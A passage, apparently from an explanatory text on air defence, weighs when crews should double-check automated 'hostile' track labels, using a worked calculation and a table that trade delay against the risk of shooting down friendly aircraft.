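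Hiding the label, calling headquarters and hearing an objection all cause delay. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often the label is wrong. If one in 20 tracks labelled hostile is friendly, and a check would catch 60% of those errors, the check saves a friendly aircraft on 3% of those tracks. If losing a friendly aircraft and missing a threat are equally bad, and the check never makes the crew reject a real threat, it is worth making as long as the delay raises the chance of missing a real threat by less than 0.03 / 0.95, or about 3.2 percentage points.

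| Friendly tracks among those labelled hostile | Missing a threat, compared with losing a friend | Largest acceptable rise in missed threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Equally bad | 3.2 points |
| 1 in 20 | Nine times as bad | 0.35 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | Equally bad | 0.06 points |

The last row might describe a heavy ballistic-missile attack, in which almost any delay would do more harm than good. The first row might describe a few unidentified aircraft near a friendly airfield, where a ten-second call could easily be worth making. A sensible procedure would therefore require the slower checks only for tracks that could be aircraft, and drop them once a large missile attack began. If the IFF or data link fails, more of the tracks labelled hostile will be friendly, so the crew has more reason to check. But checking also takes longer without the link, so the crew needs to have practised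 the fallback beforehand.
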